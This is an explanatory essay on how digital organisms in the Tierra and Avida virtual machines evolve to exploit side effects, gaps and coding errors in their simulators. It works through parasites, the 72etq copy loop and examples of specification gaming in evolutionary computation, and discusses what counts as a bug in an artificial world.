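# Digital organisms exploiting unintended behaviours of their virtual machines and simulators

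## How programs evolve inside a virtual machine

Tierra is a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray first ran in January 1990. In Tierra, a single flipped bit can make an 80-instruction self-copying program calculate its own length as 45, so its offspring lacks the copying code. The offspring still multiplies by running the copying code of a complete program nearby.

Both programs are digital organisms, programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer and evolve through copying errors and competition. The experimenter writes one ancestor and a machine that makes occasional mistakes, and variants that leave more copies then crowd out those that leave fewer. Digital organisms appeal to biologists because they evolve quickly. In *Avida*, a guide to Tierra's best-known successor, Ofria and Wilke estimated that a desktop computer could take 10,000 organisms through 20,000 generations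 in a day, while a similar experiment with bacteria had taken more than a decade. Researchers kept finding organisms that exploited some detail of the simulated computer that its designer had never intended as a rule of the simulated world. It is hard to see how this happens without knowing how the machine carries out single instructions. Most of the record comes from the designers themselves, in Ray's papers and manual for Tierra and in accounts by the people who built Avida.

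### The simulated computer

A processor runs a program one instruction at a time. The program is a row of machine instructions in memory, each of which makes the processor do something small, such as add one to a number, move a value, or jump to another place in the row. The processor holds the few numbers it is working on in registers, and another number, the instruction pointer, gives the address of the next instruction. The processor fetches the instruction at that address, decodes it, executes it, moves the pointer forward one place and repeats the cycle. Because the program is stored as numbers in memory, it can copy itself like any other data, by moving one instruction after another into empty space.

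Tierra is a virtual machine, meaning software that imitates a computer and executes the organisms' instructions. Each organism has a virtual processor with four working registers, a flag that records errors and a ten-place stack for storing values. The organisms share one memory, called the soup, which usually had room for 60,000 instructions. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) gave two reasons for not running them directly on a real processor. First, evolving code might become a virus that nobody could eradicate, whereas the real computer treats an organism in a virtual machine only as data. Second, real machine languages are brittle, in that almost any random change to a working program breaks it.

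Brittleness was also other people's objection to the project. In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray (1993) recalled that when he visited the artificial-life group at Los Alamos and Santa Fe in October 1989, everyone except Steen Rasmussen, who was trying something similar, doubted that random mutation of computer code would ever produce anything but junk. Ray took the objection seriously enough to design a new machine language around it.

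Tierra's language has 32 instructions, each coded in five bits, and none of them contains a number. A program that needs the number four has to make it by clearing a register, setting the lowest bit to one and shifting the result left twice. Core War, a game in which programs fight over a shared memory, has only ten kinds of instruction in some versions, but they include numbers. When Ray counted each combination of instruction and numbers separately, the set had about 100 billion members, so a mutation had far too many possible results.

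Jumps posed a similar problem, because ordinary machine code names the exact address to jump to, and that address becomes wrong when anything in between grows or shrinks. Ray borrowed a solution from molecules, which find each other by matching shapes. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when executed, and short patterns of these two, called templates, serve as addresses. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* gives the example of a jump followed by the pattern 0001. The machine searches in both directions for the nearest complement, 1110, and execution resumes just after it.

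If there is no 1110 within the search limit, the machine sets the error flag, ignores the jump and goes on to the next instruction. Ray recommended treating all meaningless code this way. Random changes will sooner or later produce every possible error, so the processor has to handle all of them without crashing the computer, and the simplest way is to do nothing. As a result, any sequence of Tierran instructions will run, though hardly any do something useful. The designer also has to decide what happens in situations no human programmer would deliberately create, and organisms are subject to those defaults even if nobody thought about them carefully.

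### One life cycle in Tierra

Ray wrote the ancestor as a test program for debugging the simulator and gave no thought to making it easy to evolve. Its 80 instructions include 48 do-nothing instructions, arranged in twelve templates of four.

The ancestor starts by measuring itself. It searches backwards for the template 1111, which marks its beginning, then forwards for 1110, which marks its end, and subtracts one address from the other. It puts the result, 80, in a register and executes the allocate instruction, which reserves a block of that size for the offspring. Then it calls its copy procedure, which follows the template 1100. The procedure is a loop that copies one instruction from the mother's address to the daughter's and reduces a counter by one. If the counter has reached zero, the loop stops. Otherwise, it moves both addresses on by one and repeats. Each of the eighty passes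 takes ten instructions, so the loop accounts for nearly all of the 839 instructions needed to produce the first offspring. Later offspring take 813 because the mother does not measure itself again.

Finally, the mother executes the divide instruction, which gives the daughter its own instruction pointer and ends the mother's write access to the daughter's block, making them two separate organisms.

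Tierra's closest equivalent to a cell wall is its restriction on where organisms may write in memory. An organism may write only in its own block and in the one it has reserved for an offspring. The machine also limits how large the offspring's block may be and when a birth may go ahead. Core World, a system that Rasmussen built in 1990, showed the need for such a restriction. According to Ofria and Wilke, its programs began copying code into one another until no proper self-replicator survived. Ray's restriction applies only to writing, so any organism may still read and execute its neighbour's code.

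The 45-instruction parasite depends on this. In the ancestor, the copy procedure's template, 1100, occupies positions 40 to 43, counting from zero. Flipping the lowest bit of the instruction at position 42 changes the template to 1110, the same as the end marker. The forward search then stops there, so the organism computes a length of 45 and its daughter receives only instructions 0 to 44, without the copy procedure. The daughter has no 1100 template, so when it calls for one, the search continues into the soup. If a complete organism lies within the search limit (generally 200 to 400 instructions), the daughter's instruction pointer moves into that organism's code. The registers still hold the daughter's own location and size, so the borrowed loop copies the parasite. The program's manual, *Tierra Simulator V5.0* (Ray, 1998), reproduces a debugger screen that shows a parasite running code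 outside its own block. The block begins at address 12,595, and the instruction pointer is at 12,572, 23 instructions before it.

The organisms all share one real processor. Tierra's operating system, which allocates memory and processor time, keeps them in a circular queue and gives each a time slice, the number of instructions it may execute before the next one gets its turn. A newborn joins the queue just ahead of its mother, which puts it at the back of the line. Ray could also make the slice depend on the organism's length, and this setting strongly affects which sizes outcompete the others.

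Without deaths, the soup would soon fill up and everything would stop. When it is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts killing organisms. The reaper also uses a queue, with newborns at the bottom and the next organism to die at the top. An organism moves up one place when it executes an instruction that ends in an error, unless the organism ahead has made more errors. It can move down one place when it succeeds at either of two difficult instructions. Programs that work badly therefore tend to die early, and most of the others eventually die of old age. To kill an organism, the reaper frees its memory and removes it from both queues. The code stays in the soup until something overwrites it.

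The soup starts with a single ancestor and fills after about 400,000 instructions have run, by which point it holds some 375 organisms and their unfinished offspring. Once it is full, most organisms at first reproduce only once before the reaper removes them.

### Where the variation comes from

Ray built three kinds of error into the system. It flips a random bit somewhere in the soup about once every 10,000 instructions executed, so even an organism the reaper never touched would eventually accumulate fatal mutations. It also flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, which gives roughly 3 to 8 per cent of 80-instruction offspring a new mutation. Finally, the processor occasionally executes instructions incorrectly. The instruction that adds one to a register occasionally adds two, or nothing, and the instruction that shifts a number left by one bit sometimes shifts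 it by two. These errors leave the stored program unchanged, but they can spoil a measurement or send a copy to the wrong place.

None of these errors inserts or deletes an instruction. Tierran genomes change length only indirectly, when a damaged organism measures or copies itself wrongly. Templates make up 48 of the 80 instructions, so many mutations can damage one. Each do-nothing instruction in a template has five bits. Flipping any one of four bits turns it into some other instruction and destroys the template, but flipping the fifth turns it into the other do-nothing instruction and leaves a template with a different address. The mutation at position 42 is of this second kind.

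When Ray switched mutation off to stop evolution, the organisms kept evolving through a source of variation he had not put in. He traced it to parasites, which copy sloppily and move pieces of code from one organism to another. This is probably because they do not distinguish living code from dead or half-built code, though he said that the mechanism had not been worked out. Because setting the error rates to zero did not give him full control over heredity, he had to add a rule that organisms breed true for ecological experiments with parasites.

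Whether genomes grew or shrank over longer runs depended on how Ray had set the time slices. When the setting favoured small organisms, small parasites proliferated. In his longest runs, the setting favoured no size, and genome lengths stayed in the 80s for at least 178 million executed instructions. They then jumped to between about 400 and 800 within another one or two million. One run that favoured large organisms produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions. The smallest evolved organism listed in the manual that could copy itself without a host has 22 instructions.

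### What Avida changed

Avida grew out of an attempt to make Tierra's organisms do arithmetic. Ofria and Wilke report that in 1992 the physicist Chris Adami monitored the organisms' inputs and outputs, and gave extra processor time to any organism that output the sum of two input numbers. Simple tasks evolved, but Tierra was awkward to experiment with, and in 1993 Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began work on Avida.

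Each organism in Avida has a private, circular memory, in which execution passes from the last instruction back to the first. By default, organisms cannot read or write one another's genomes, so parasites like Tierra's cannot arise unless the experimenter turns that access on. The world has a fixed number of cells that hold one organism each, rather than a soup that fills up. When the system puts a newborn into an occupied cell, the occupant dies.

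Copying also works differently, because an Avida organism uses movable markers called heads, whereas the Tierran ancestor keeps addresses in registers and does arithmetic on them. The allocate instruction adds space between the end of the program and its beginning. The copy instruction copies what is under the read head to the write head's position and moves both heads forward by one. The divide instruction cuts off the stretch between the two heads as the offspring's genome, discards anything beyond the write head and, by default, resets the parent to its initial state. An organism will reproduce if its heads are in the right places and it repeats the copy instruction often enough.

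Avida keeps Tierra's templates but uses three do-nothing instructions instead of two. They match in a circle, with A matching B, B matching C and C matching A. When placed directly after certain other instructions, they also select the register those instructions act on, so the same symbol can be part of an address in one place and a modifier in another. Every sequence of instructions is syntactically valid. If an organism executes a divide instruction without having reserved memory, the machine ignores the instruction and adds one to a count of failures, which the experimenter can penalise.

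Most mutations in Avida come from the copy instruction, which has a chosen probability of writing a random instruction in place of the right one. The experimenter can add insertions, deletions and random changes to living organisms. Ofria and Wilke also describe implicit mutations, which come from an organism's own faulty way of copying, for example when it skips a passage or copies one twice. The experimenter can't adjust the rate of these mutations, but the system can reject every offspring that would always differ from its parent, a feature apparently based on experience with Tierra.

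The largest change is merit, the number that sets an organism's share of processor time. An organism with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same period. In the default environment, organisms raise their merit by performing any of nine logic operations on numbers they read in. The system checks only that the output is correct for the input, so organisms can use any method. Ofria and Wilke remark that some of these methods surprise human observers.

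A program's new merit takes effect only when it divides, and it applies to both parent and offspring. The designers chose this delay partly because, if merit changed immediately, mutants that performed tasks but never divided could take up the processor time and stop reproduction.

These rewards strongly affect what evolves. In an experiment that Ofria and Wilke summarise, fifty populations earned merit only for the hardest of the nine operations, and none of them evolved it. This operation compares two inputs bit by bit to test whether they are equal. Another fifty populations earned merit for the eight simpler operations as well, and 23 of them evolved the hardest one, each with a different program.

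### Selection with and without a fitness function

In most evolutionary computing, the candidates do not copy themselves. In a genetic algorithm, the standard method, the experimenter writes a fitness function that scores each candidate. The candidates are passive data, and the software copies the high-scoring ones with small changes, repeating the process until one is good enough. Ray thought this was a dead end for studying life, because organisms that do not copy themselves cannot influence what counts as success, so selection can produce only what the experimenter thought to specify.

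Tierra has no score. An organism succeeds if copies of it exist later on, by whatever means, and organisms soon began using one another to reproduce. Ray wrote that at first they could improve only by copying themselves more efficiently under the rules of the time slices and the reaper. Once parasites had appeared, selection also favoured organisms that resisted them, and then parasites that got round the resistance. The designer still influences selection in such a world. A constant time slice favours small organisms, because they finish a copy sooner, and the reaper's queue works against programs that make errors. These biases are built into the system's rules, where they are easier to overlook than a score would be.

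Avida lies in between. Ofria and Adami, in *Evolution of Genetic Organization in Digital Organisms*, describe its populations as adapting to self-reproduction, which is intrinsic to them, and to a landscape of rewards that the researcher lays over it. They measure fitness as the number of offspring per unit of time, relative to the ancestor. Merit governs how many instructions an organism executes in that time, so apart from mutations that cripple offspring,

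$$\text{offspring per unit time} \propto \frac{\text{merit}}{\text{instructions executed per offspring}}.$$

A logic operation that doubles an organism's merit lets it reproduce faster as long as the extra code less than doubles the work of producing an offspring. Merit does not help an organism that cannot copy itself, because it only increases the speed at which the organism's program runs.

The way a system selects programs suggests where unintended behaviours are likely to appear. In a genetic algorithm, a candidate may get a high score in a way the experimenter did not intend. Tierra assigns no score, so unexpected successes have to come through copying, memory, processor time or neighbouring programs. An Avida organism can gain an unintended advantage either by satisfying the check on its outputs or by using some feature of the virtual machine to produce offspring with fewer resources.

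Whichever kind of world they inhabit, the organisms are affected only by what the code does. They have no contact with the chips underneath, and the designer's intentions affect them only as far as the program carries them out. In his Tierra manual, Ray described the file that matches bit patterns to instructions as a simple way to play with the simulator's "physics and chemistry". Ray (1995), in *Operating System*, counted the rules for allocating memory and processor time as part of the same physics, whose possibilities evolution would explore. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that the instruction set, the memory and the operating system together make up the complete "physics and chemistry" of the digital organism's universe. Taken literally, that would include the programmer's mistakes.

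## Coding errors, gaps in the rules and unforeseen uses of the rules

People use the word "bug" for several different causes of unexpected behaviour in evolving programs. The programmer may have made a mistake, the rules may have been incomplete, the rules may have worked as written but allowed something nobody had noticed, or the experimenter may have rewarded the wrong thing. These cases need different repairs, and the claim that an artificial world has no bugs is far more plausible for some of them than for others.

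### Four things people call bugs

A coding error is a place where the code contradicts the stated rules, meaning what the designer wrote down or demonstrably wanted the world to do. The designer can fix such an error without changing the rules. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the brakes that stop an aircraft on a carrier deck, and near-perfect controllers appeared suspiciously early. They created a force so large that its value overflowed the computer's storage and became zero, which the simulator scored as a very gentle landing. This was a coding error because the simulator's law relating force to deceleration was correct. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects this and 31 other anecdotes from the researchers involved, and most of the examples below rest on similar first-hand accounts.

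A gap is a situation that the stated rules do not cover, so the code determines what happens by default. Suppose a designer writes that the allocate instruction reserves 80 places in memory. The rule does not specify what those places contain at first, so they could hold zeros or the remains of a dead organism without contradicting it. If the designer has to add a rule before anyone can call the behaviour right or wrong, the behaviour comes from a gap and not a coding error.

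A solution that exploits a gap in a specification can still be correct. Babak Hodjat evolved sets of rules for a multiplexer, a device that passes on one of several input signals, and some of the sets looked too small to do the job. The experimenters expected to find a bug in the fitness calculation, but when they tested one of these solutions on every possible case, it got all of them right. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. The solution exploited a gap if the specification left that order open.

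In an unforeseen use of the rules, the stated rules permit everything that happens, which can be checked by finding the rule that permits each step. Ray describes an example from Tierra in which every instruction worked as specified. The ancestor measures itself from the templates at its two ends, but in one run organisms evolved that had no template at the end. They found the beginning and a template in the middle, subtracted to get half their length, and doubled it by shifting the number one bit to the left.

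The last of the four is a misspecified fitness function, where the score is wrong even though the simulated world may work correctly. Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks in a simulated landscape and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk, but they evolved into tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some adding a somersault to get further. The physics needed no repair, since tall things do fall over under gravity. Sims let each creature settle before the scoring began, and falling no longer gave an advantage. This kind of mistake can be identified by changing only the score and checking whether the behaviour remains possible but loses its advantage. It cannot occur in Tierra, which has no score, but designers of learning agents constantly encounter it in their reward functions.

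Some episodes fit more than one class. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their formula for the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms in the same place. One could call this a gap in the rules, since the formula gave an answer for a situation that the physicists had not considered. Lehman and colleagues list it under misspecified fitness functions. Both descriptions are right, because the formula served as both the law of the simulated world and the score. The physicists changed the formula to rule this out, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

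The collection sorts its stories into its own four groups, based on how the results struck the experimenters: misspecified fitness functions, exploited bugs, legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and resemblances to biology. The last group includes Tierra's parasites and a case from Avida in which organisms doubled their genomes through what the collection calls an unintended mechanism in the copying loop. A behaviour can closely resemble something in nature and still depend on an unintended detail of the code, so the resemblance does not help to decide which kind of "bug" it is.

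### Is parasitism an exploit?

The 45-instruction parasite reproduces by running a neighbour's copying code, and the existing rules allow every step. Template searches can continue past the edge of an organism's own block of memory. Ray's memory protection restricts only writing, so the parasite can read and run its neighbour's code, and it writes only where any organism may.

Some of the parasite's successors are harder to classify. Ray found 80-instruction organisms that differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions, and he called them hyper-parasites. When a parasite calls a hyper-parasite's copy procedure, it gets one offspring. The procedure then jumps into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. The code there measures the hyper-parasite again and puts its location and size into the registers of the parasite's processor, which is running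 the code. From then on, that processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

Tierra's operating system does not prevent this, even though it looks more like theft, because its protection covers memory and not registers. The parasite's processor overwrote its own registers by executing ordinary instructions in code that it was allowed to execute. The result is bad for the parasite, but it is still a use of the rules as they stand.

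It is less certain that Ray failed to foresee parasitism than that his rules permitted it. In his 1993 essay, he recalled that he had meant his first machine and first program only as a starting point and expected to spend years improving them. After the night of 3 January 1990, his work turned from designing to observing, which suggests that he was surprised. But in his 1991 paper, he wrote that the operating system and instruction set together determine which interactions are possible, and gave parasite and host as an example. He published that after he had seen the parasites, so it does not show what he had in mind beforehand. If he had never considered whether a template search could leave an organism's block, parasitism could arguably be called a gap in the rules. It seems more likely that he had, since a designer who decides to protect memory only against writing has presumably thought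 about reading and executing too.

Ray used Peter Cariani's account of emergence, in which a system shows something emergent when it stops behaving as the observer's model predicts. Whether a behaviour is unforeseen likewise depends on who was watching and when. Anyone who runs Tierra today expects parasites, though what the rules permit has not changed.

Ray's pleasure at the parasites does not affect their classification. He had good reason to be pleased, because they affected the rest of the community. When he started a soup with 20 sizes of host, only the eight smallest were left after 30 million instructions. When he added one kind of parasite to the same mixture, 16 size classes, counting the parasite, were left after 35 million. Someone studying self-sufficient replicators would have found the parasites a nuisance and could have confined the template search to an organism's own block.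 That change would have added a rule and created a different world, whereas Feldt's overflow required a repair to an existing rule.

### The argument that an artificial world has no bugs

There is a more radical way of defending the parasites, which would excuse every other exploit as well:

1. The physics of an artificial world is whatever its code does.
2. Organisms in that world can do only what its physics allows.
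3. So nothing an organism does breaks the laws of its world.
4. So no organism ever exploits a bug.

The premises are close to Ray's view that the rules of the simulated computer make up all of the organisms' physics, but he did not draw the conclusion.

The first step depends on whether "rules" means the rules as the designer describes them or as the computer carries them out. The two are the same in a program without mistakes. Where they differ, the argument works only with the second meaning, which makes the step true by definition. The second step then adds little beyond excluding outside interference, such as an experimenter editing the soup during a run. The third follows from the first two, but it would follow equally for any program, however badly written. For example, Feldt's simulated aircraft were obeying the simulator's physics, as the computer carried it out, when an enormous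 force turned into zero.

The last step follows only if exploiting a bug means breaking a law of physics. A burglar who opens a badly made lock with a hairpin exploits a flaw in the lock without breaking any such law. The same ambiguity arose when Punch's physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics and his team asked in return why the physicists' model had not caught the edge condition, according to Lehman and colleagues. The physicists meant the laws that govern carbon, but the search had only the model to work with and had not violated the model's rules.

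### Designers' purposes

A bug is ordinarily understood as a mismatch between the code and what somebody wanted it to do, a definition that does not refer to the organism exploiting it. In a similar debate among philosophers of computing, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, imagine a program whose author meant it to multiply two numbers but accidentally wrote it to add them. Every copy adds flawlessly. A screwdriver can be worse than others of its type, but no copy of this program is worse than any other, so they conclude that the copies do not malfunction. Dewhurst, in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, similarly argues that a programmer's error cannot make a physically sound computing mechanism miscompute. He was replying to Fresco and Primiero, who count malfunction as only one of several types of miscomputation.

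This supports the part of the "no bugs" argument about organisms and their world, because the virtual machine does what its code makes it do. It does not support the whole argument, because Floridi and colleagues still find an error in the program that adds. They place the error in the design and hold the designer responsible. That is enough for a coding error, which requires only that the code and the stated rules disagree.

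In a system like Tierra, the designer has hardly any purpose for the organisms to frustrate. Ray wanted evolution to find forms that exploit whatever possibilities the medium offers. This is a good reason not to call parasitism a bug, but it does not apply to breaches of the specific rules he set. If a fault in the memory protection had let organisms write over their neighbours, it would have been a coding error even if the results had been fascinating.

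These categories can be hard to apply in practice, because designers seldom write everything down and may decide what they meant only after seeing what happened. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has occurred. The best protection is probably to count as stated rules only what the designer wrote or clearly showed before the result came in, and to treat the rest as gaps. By this standard, some of what people call coding errors will be gaps.

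A quirk of a virtual machine or simulator can be a real part of a digital organism's environment and still be a bug. Living things also exploit many oddities of chemistry, and nobody calls those bugs, but chemistry has no specification to depart from.

### Worlds as models of biology

Many people run artificial worlds to learn about living things, but a simulation can follow its code exactly and still be wrong about what it models. Bullock, in *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds*, describes three attitudes to such simulations. Ray and the biologist Richard Lenski represent "digital naturalism", which treats digital organisms almost as another kingdom of life. Mark Bedau regards the simulations as models, but thinks the right ones can settle empirical questions. Bullock defends the third view, that they are tools for thinking, like equations and thought experiments. He worries that it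 is much easier to build a simulation that does something interesting than to find out why it does it, so people begin to explore the program as if it were a piece of nature. Huneman argues that artificial-life simulations of evolution supply only candidate explanations for patterns in the real world.

If they are right, a quirk of the code can do harm that the "no bugs" argument leaves out, because a researcher may mistake its effects for biology. People who build agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals, call such a result an artefact. *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) defines and classifies errors and artefacts and suggests ways to avoid them while building and testing a model.

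One of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected shows how hard it can be to distinguish between coding errors, gaps in the rules and unforeseen uses of the rules. Peter Krcah evolved swimming creatures, one of which had a tiny, useless fin on its back, rather like a vestigial organ. The fin had begun as a large block. Krcah's mutation code could shrink or move a body part but never remove one, so once the block got in the way, it shrank to the smallest permitted size and moved to where it did the least harm. We can learn little from this about why animals keep vestigial organs, unless something similar makes their organs hard to remove.

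In the other case, a researcher wrongly suspected an artefact. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, was using a simulation called Aevol to study organisms that secrete a substance which benefits their neighbours but reduces the fitness of the organism making it. When this penalty was increased, most populations quickly lost the secretion genes. A few kept them, and did so again when the experimenters repeated the run from the same starting population. In these populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with essential metabolic genes, so a mutation could hardly remove one without damaging the other. Frénoy thought this was probably an uninteresting artefact of Aevol, until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that real genes overlap too. Whether the result was an artefact depended on a fact about biology, and settling it required no change to the code.

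Ray's answer to these objections is that Tierra is not a model. He describes digital organisms as independent instances of life, and if they don't represent other life, they cannot misrepresent it. *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) examines when a simulation of something becomes another instance of it, using Tierra and Avida as examples. Ray's answer has some force for evolution, at least, because the programs in Tierra really do copy themselves, vary and compete. They can differ from other organisms and still be useful for studying evolution, as yeast is despite its differences from elephants.

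Unknown quirks in a simulator matter more when someone compares its organisms with living ones. Ray noted that Tierra's hosts and parasites rise and fall in the same kind of cycle as predators and prey. This happens partly because Tierra's reaper kills organisms sooner if they make errors. When hosts are scarce, the parasites' calls find no copying code and fail, so the parasites die sooner. Ray published the reaper's rule, so a biologist can judge how far the comparison holds. If an unknown quirk had been killing the parasites, the cycle would have looked the same, but its resemblance to predator and prey cycles would have meant something different.

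### The compiler and the host computer

A program's code exists in more than one form. A compiler translates the designer's source text into instructions for a particular kind of processor, and a particular computer then runs them. Floridi and colleagues consider a correct program that a faulty compiler translates wrongly, and they blame the compiler. For an artificial world, it is unclear whether the physics is the source text or the translation.

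Arithmetic can raise the same question even when nobody has made a mistake. Computers usually store fractions in a rounded form called floating point, which few modellers think of as one of their assumptions. In *The Ghost in the Model*, Polhill, Izquierdo and Gotts (2003) explored the effects of the resulting errors in two published agent-based models.

Adrian Thompson's experiment with a reconfigurable chip is a more extreme case. He evolved a circuit to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. According to Lehman and colleagues, the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that one chip. When Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, it performed worse. His circuits ran directly on the hardware, without a virtual machine, and neither he nor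 Polhill's group was working with digital organisms. These cases show that a result can depend on the underlying machine, but they don't show how often that happens in systems like Tierra.

Defining the physics as whatever happens with this compiler on this computer would save the "no bugs" argument, but it conflicts with Ray's own view. Under that definition, which is consistent, two computers that round differently contain two universes, each without bugs. Ray held that it makes no difference to a digital organism whether its computer consists of silicon chips, vacuum tubes or mechanical switches. He used a virtual machine partly so that he could move it to new computers as the old ones became obsolete. Moving a world makes sense only if it remains the same world, and checking that requires a description of its rules that doesn't depend on either computer and that the code can therefore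 contradict.

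## Instruction side effects and copying quirks

Tierra has an instruction that flips the lowest bit of a register. Ray's ancestor program uses it to turn a zero into a one, as a step in making larger numbers. The same instruction also subtracts one from any odd number and adds one to any even number. Most instructions have several such effects, and the designer may have had only one in mind. Selection acts only on whether a program leaves more copies, so a program can come to depend on any of these effects. It can also depend on things that no single instruction does, such as the order in which the machine applies a set of rules, or how often a copying loop checks whether it has finished.

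### A bit flip that subtracts one

*Tierra Update* (Ray, 1991), an announcement Ray sent out when he released Tierra's source code, includes the code of one organism that uses the bit flip in this way. Ray had let a run continue for fifteen billion instructions without examining it in detail, then worked through the program of one organism from the end of the run. It had 36 instructions, compared with the ancestor's 80. Tierra had named it 72etq, apparently because it reserves 72 places in memory.

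The ancestor's copy loop executes ten instructions for every instruction it copies. Six do the work, and the other four are do-nothing instructions that form the template for the exit jump. On every pass but the last, the processor skips the exit jump but still steps through the template that follows it.

Each pass of the evolved loop executes 18 instructions to copy three, or six per instruction copied. Programmers call this technique loop unrolling, in which they repeat the work inside a loop so that the check and the jump back run less often. Ray recognised it at once, but thought no human would write it in this style "unless perhaps very intoxicated".

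After measuring itself, 72etq shifts the result one bit to the left, which doubles 36 to 72, and then reserves that much memory. In this run, an organism's time slice was as long as its block of memory, so the doubled block brought twice the processor time. The register that holds the doubled size is also the counter for the copy loop, so the count starts at 72 although there are only 36 instructions to copy. The loop therefore has to subtract two for each instruction it copies. It copies three instructions per pass, so it has to subtract six, which it does with five instructions that subtract one and the bit flip.

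It can do so because of the doubling. A doubled number is even, and five subtractions make it odd. The lowest bit of an odd number is one, so flipping it takes one away:

$$72 \xrightarrow{\;-5\;} 67 \xrightarrow{\;\text{flip}\;} 66 \xrightarrow{\;-5\;} 61 \xrightarrow{\;\text{flip}\;} 60 \;\cdots\; 0$$

After twelve passes the counter reaches zero, and the loop has made exactly 36 copies.

Judging from the listing, this works only for some lengths. The counter starts at twice the organism's length and drops by six per pass, so it reaches zero only if the length is a multiple of three. With 37 instructions, it would start at 74, reach 2 after twelve passes and then skip to −4, so the check for zero would never succeed. The ancestor's loop subtracts one at a time and stops correctly at any length.

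The loop would also be vulnerable to the off-by-one processor errors that Ray (1995) describes in *Mutation*. If one of these errors affects a single subtraction in the ancestor, the copy will normally be one instruction too long or too short. In 72etq, the same error would make the counter even when the processor reached the bit flip, which would then add one instead of subtracting it. The counter would be odd at that check and at every later one, so it could not reach zero unless a second error corrected the first.

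The improvement on the ancestor's ten instructions per copy comes more from losing the exit template than from unrolling the loop. With the same doubled counter, an ordinary loop would need seven instructions per copy: the copy, two subtractions, the check, two address changes and the jump. Unrolling reduces this to six, and the figure would be slightly lower without a stray jump instruction that Ray labels "junk". The evolved loop needs no exit template because it exits through Tierra's return instruction, which takes its destination from the stack.

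Ray wondered how random bit flips could have produced this design, since every component has to be in place for it to function. That claim seems too strong, at least for the doubled counter. If an organism with an ordinary loop had acquired the shift first, it would have reserved 72 places and copied 72 instructions, its own 36 and whatever lay behind them. The offspring would still have functioned, since their working code was intact, and the extra processor time would have roughly offset the extra copying. A second subtraction in the loop would then have halved the copying. The unrolling is harder to explain in steps, and no record of the intermediate forms exists because Ray had not followed the run closely.

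### The 22-instruction replicator

According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest Tierran, with 22 instructions, reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. The ancestor executed 839 instructions per offspring, so the smallest Tierran must have needed a little over 140.

To reach the reported speed, the small organism must have had a faster copy loop as well as less to copy. At the ancestor's rate of ten instructions executed for each one copied, the loop alone would have taken 220 instructions, making the organism less than four times as fast as the ancestor. A loop that executed six for each one copied would take 132 and leave about ten for everything else, including measuring, reserving memory and dividing, which would fit the reported speed. The ancestor's loop would also be six instructions long if its exit were a single instruction with no template, as it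 is in 72etq.

The return instruction makes such an exit possible through another side effect. It normally ends a procedure by removing the address that the call instruction stored on the stack and jumping to it. But return also works without a call, and will jump to whatever number is on top of the stack. A program that has stored its own starting address there can leave the copy loop and begin its next offspring with one instruction.

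Tierra's original instruction set probably encouraged this sort of use. In the simulator's manual, Ray calls the first virtual computer very poorly designed, except for the features that make its programs evolvable. A third of the instructions put numbers on the stack or take them off. Only two move a number directly between registers, and none moves numbers between registers and memory. Much of what a program can do with a number therefore involves the stack.

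In August 1991, Ray replaced all the code for the virtual processor. He was tempted to correct the design, but for historical reasons he made the new code behave exactly as the old code had. He added three alternative instruction sets a year later. The manual warns that the software may contain bugs and asks users to report them. Bugs and clumsy design call for different decisions, because a program that mishandles the call instruction departs from Ray's rules, whereas an awkward choice of instructions is one of those rules. Correcting either could still be fatal to organisms that evolved under the old behaviour. For example, the ancestor uses the bit flip only to turn zeros into ones, but 72etq would stop working if someone restricted the instruction to that use.

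### Rules that depend on their order

The order in which a machine does things also affects a program's result. Babak Hodjat's team found undersized multiplexer solutions that relied on this order. Lehman and colleagues report that the team was testing EC-star, a system for spreading evolutionary computation over many computers. Its candidates were sets of rules scored by a fitness function, so they were not digital organisms, but they relied on the machine in a similar way.

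A small made-up multiplexer shows how this saves rules and conditions. It has two data inputs, $x$ and $y$, and a selector $a$. If $a$ is 1, the output should equal $y$, and if $a$ is 0, it should equal $x$. Rules that have to be correct in any order must each describe their case in full:

- if $a = 1$ and $y = 1$, output 1
- if $a = 1$ and $y = 0$, output 0
- if $a = 0$ and $x = 1$, output 1
- if $a = 0$ and $x = 0$, output 0

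Now suppose the machine goes down the list, obeys the first rule that applies and outputs 0 if none does. Three rules are then enough:

- if $a = 1$ and $y = 1$, output 1
- if $a = 1$, output 0
- if $x = 1$, output 1

The second rule no longer has to mention $y$, because the machine reaches it only when the first rule has failed. The third can leave out $a$ for the same reason. The three rules would seem contradictory to someone who didn't know their order, and they would give wrong answers in a different order. If the third rule came first, the inputs $a = 1$, $y = 0$ and $x = 1$ would produce 1 instead of 0.

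Testing every possible input, as the EC-star team did, shows that such a solution is correct on the machine that ran it, but the solution could still fail on another machine. Checking for this would require changing the order of evaluation and running the test again.

### How Avida genomes doubled

The copying loop in Avida similarly depends on timing. The ancestor copies one instruction, checks whether it was the last in the genome, and either repeats the loop or divides. Some of its descendants had genomes about twice as long as the original 50 instructions, which came to light when reviewers queried a paper's data. According to Lehman and colleagues, this happens only when the genome has an odd number of instructions and a mutation has added a second copy instruction to the loop, so that the organism copies two instructions before each check.

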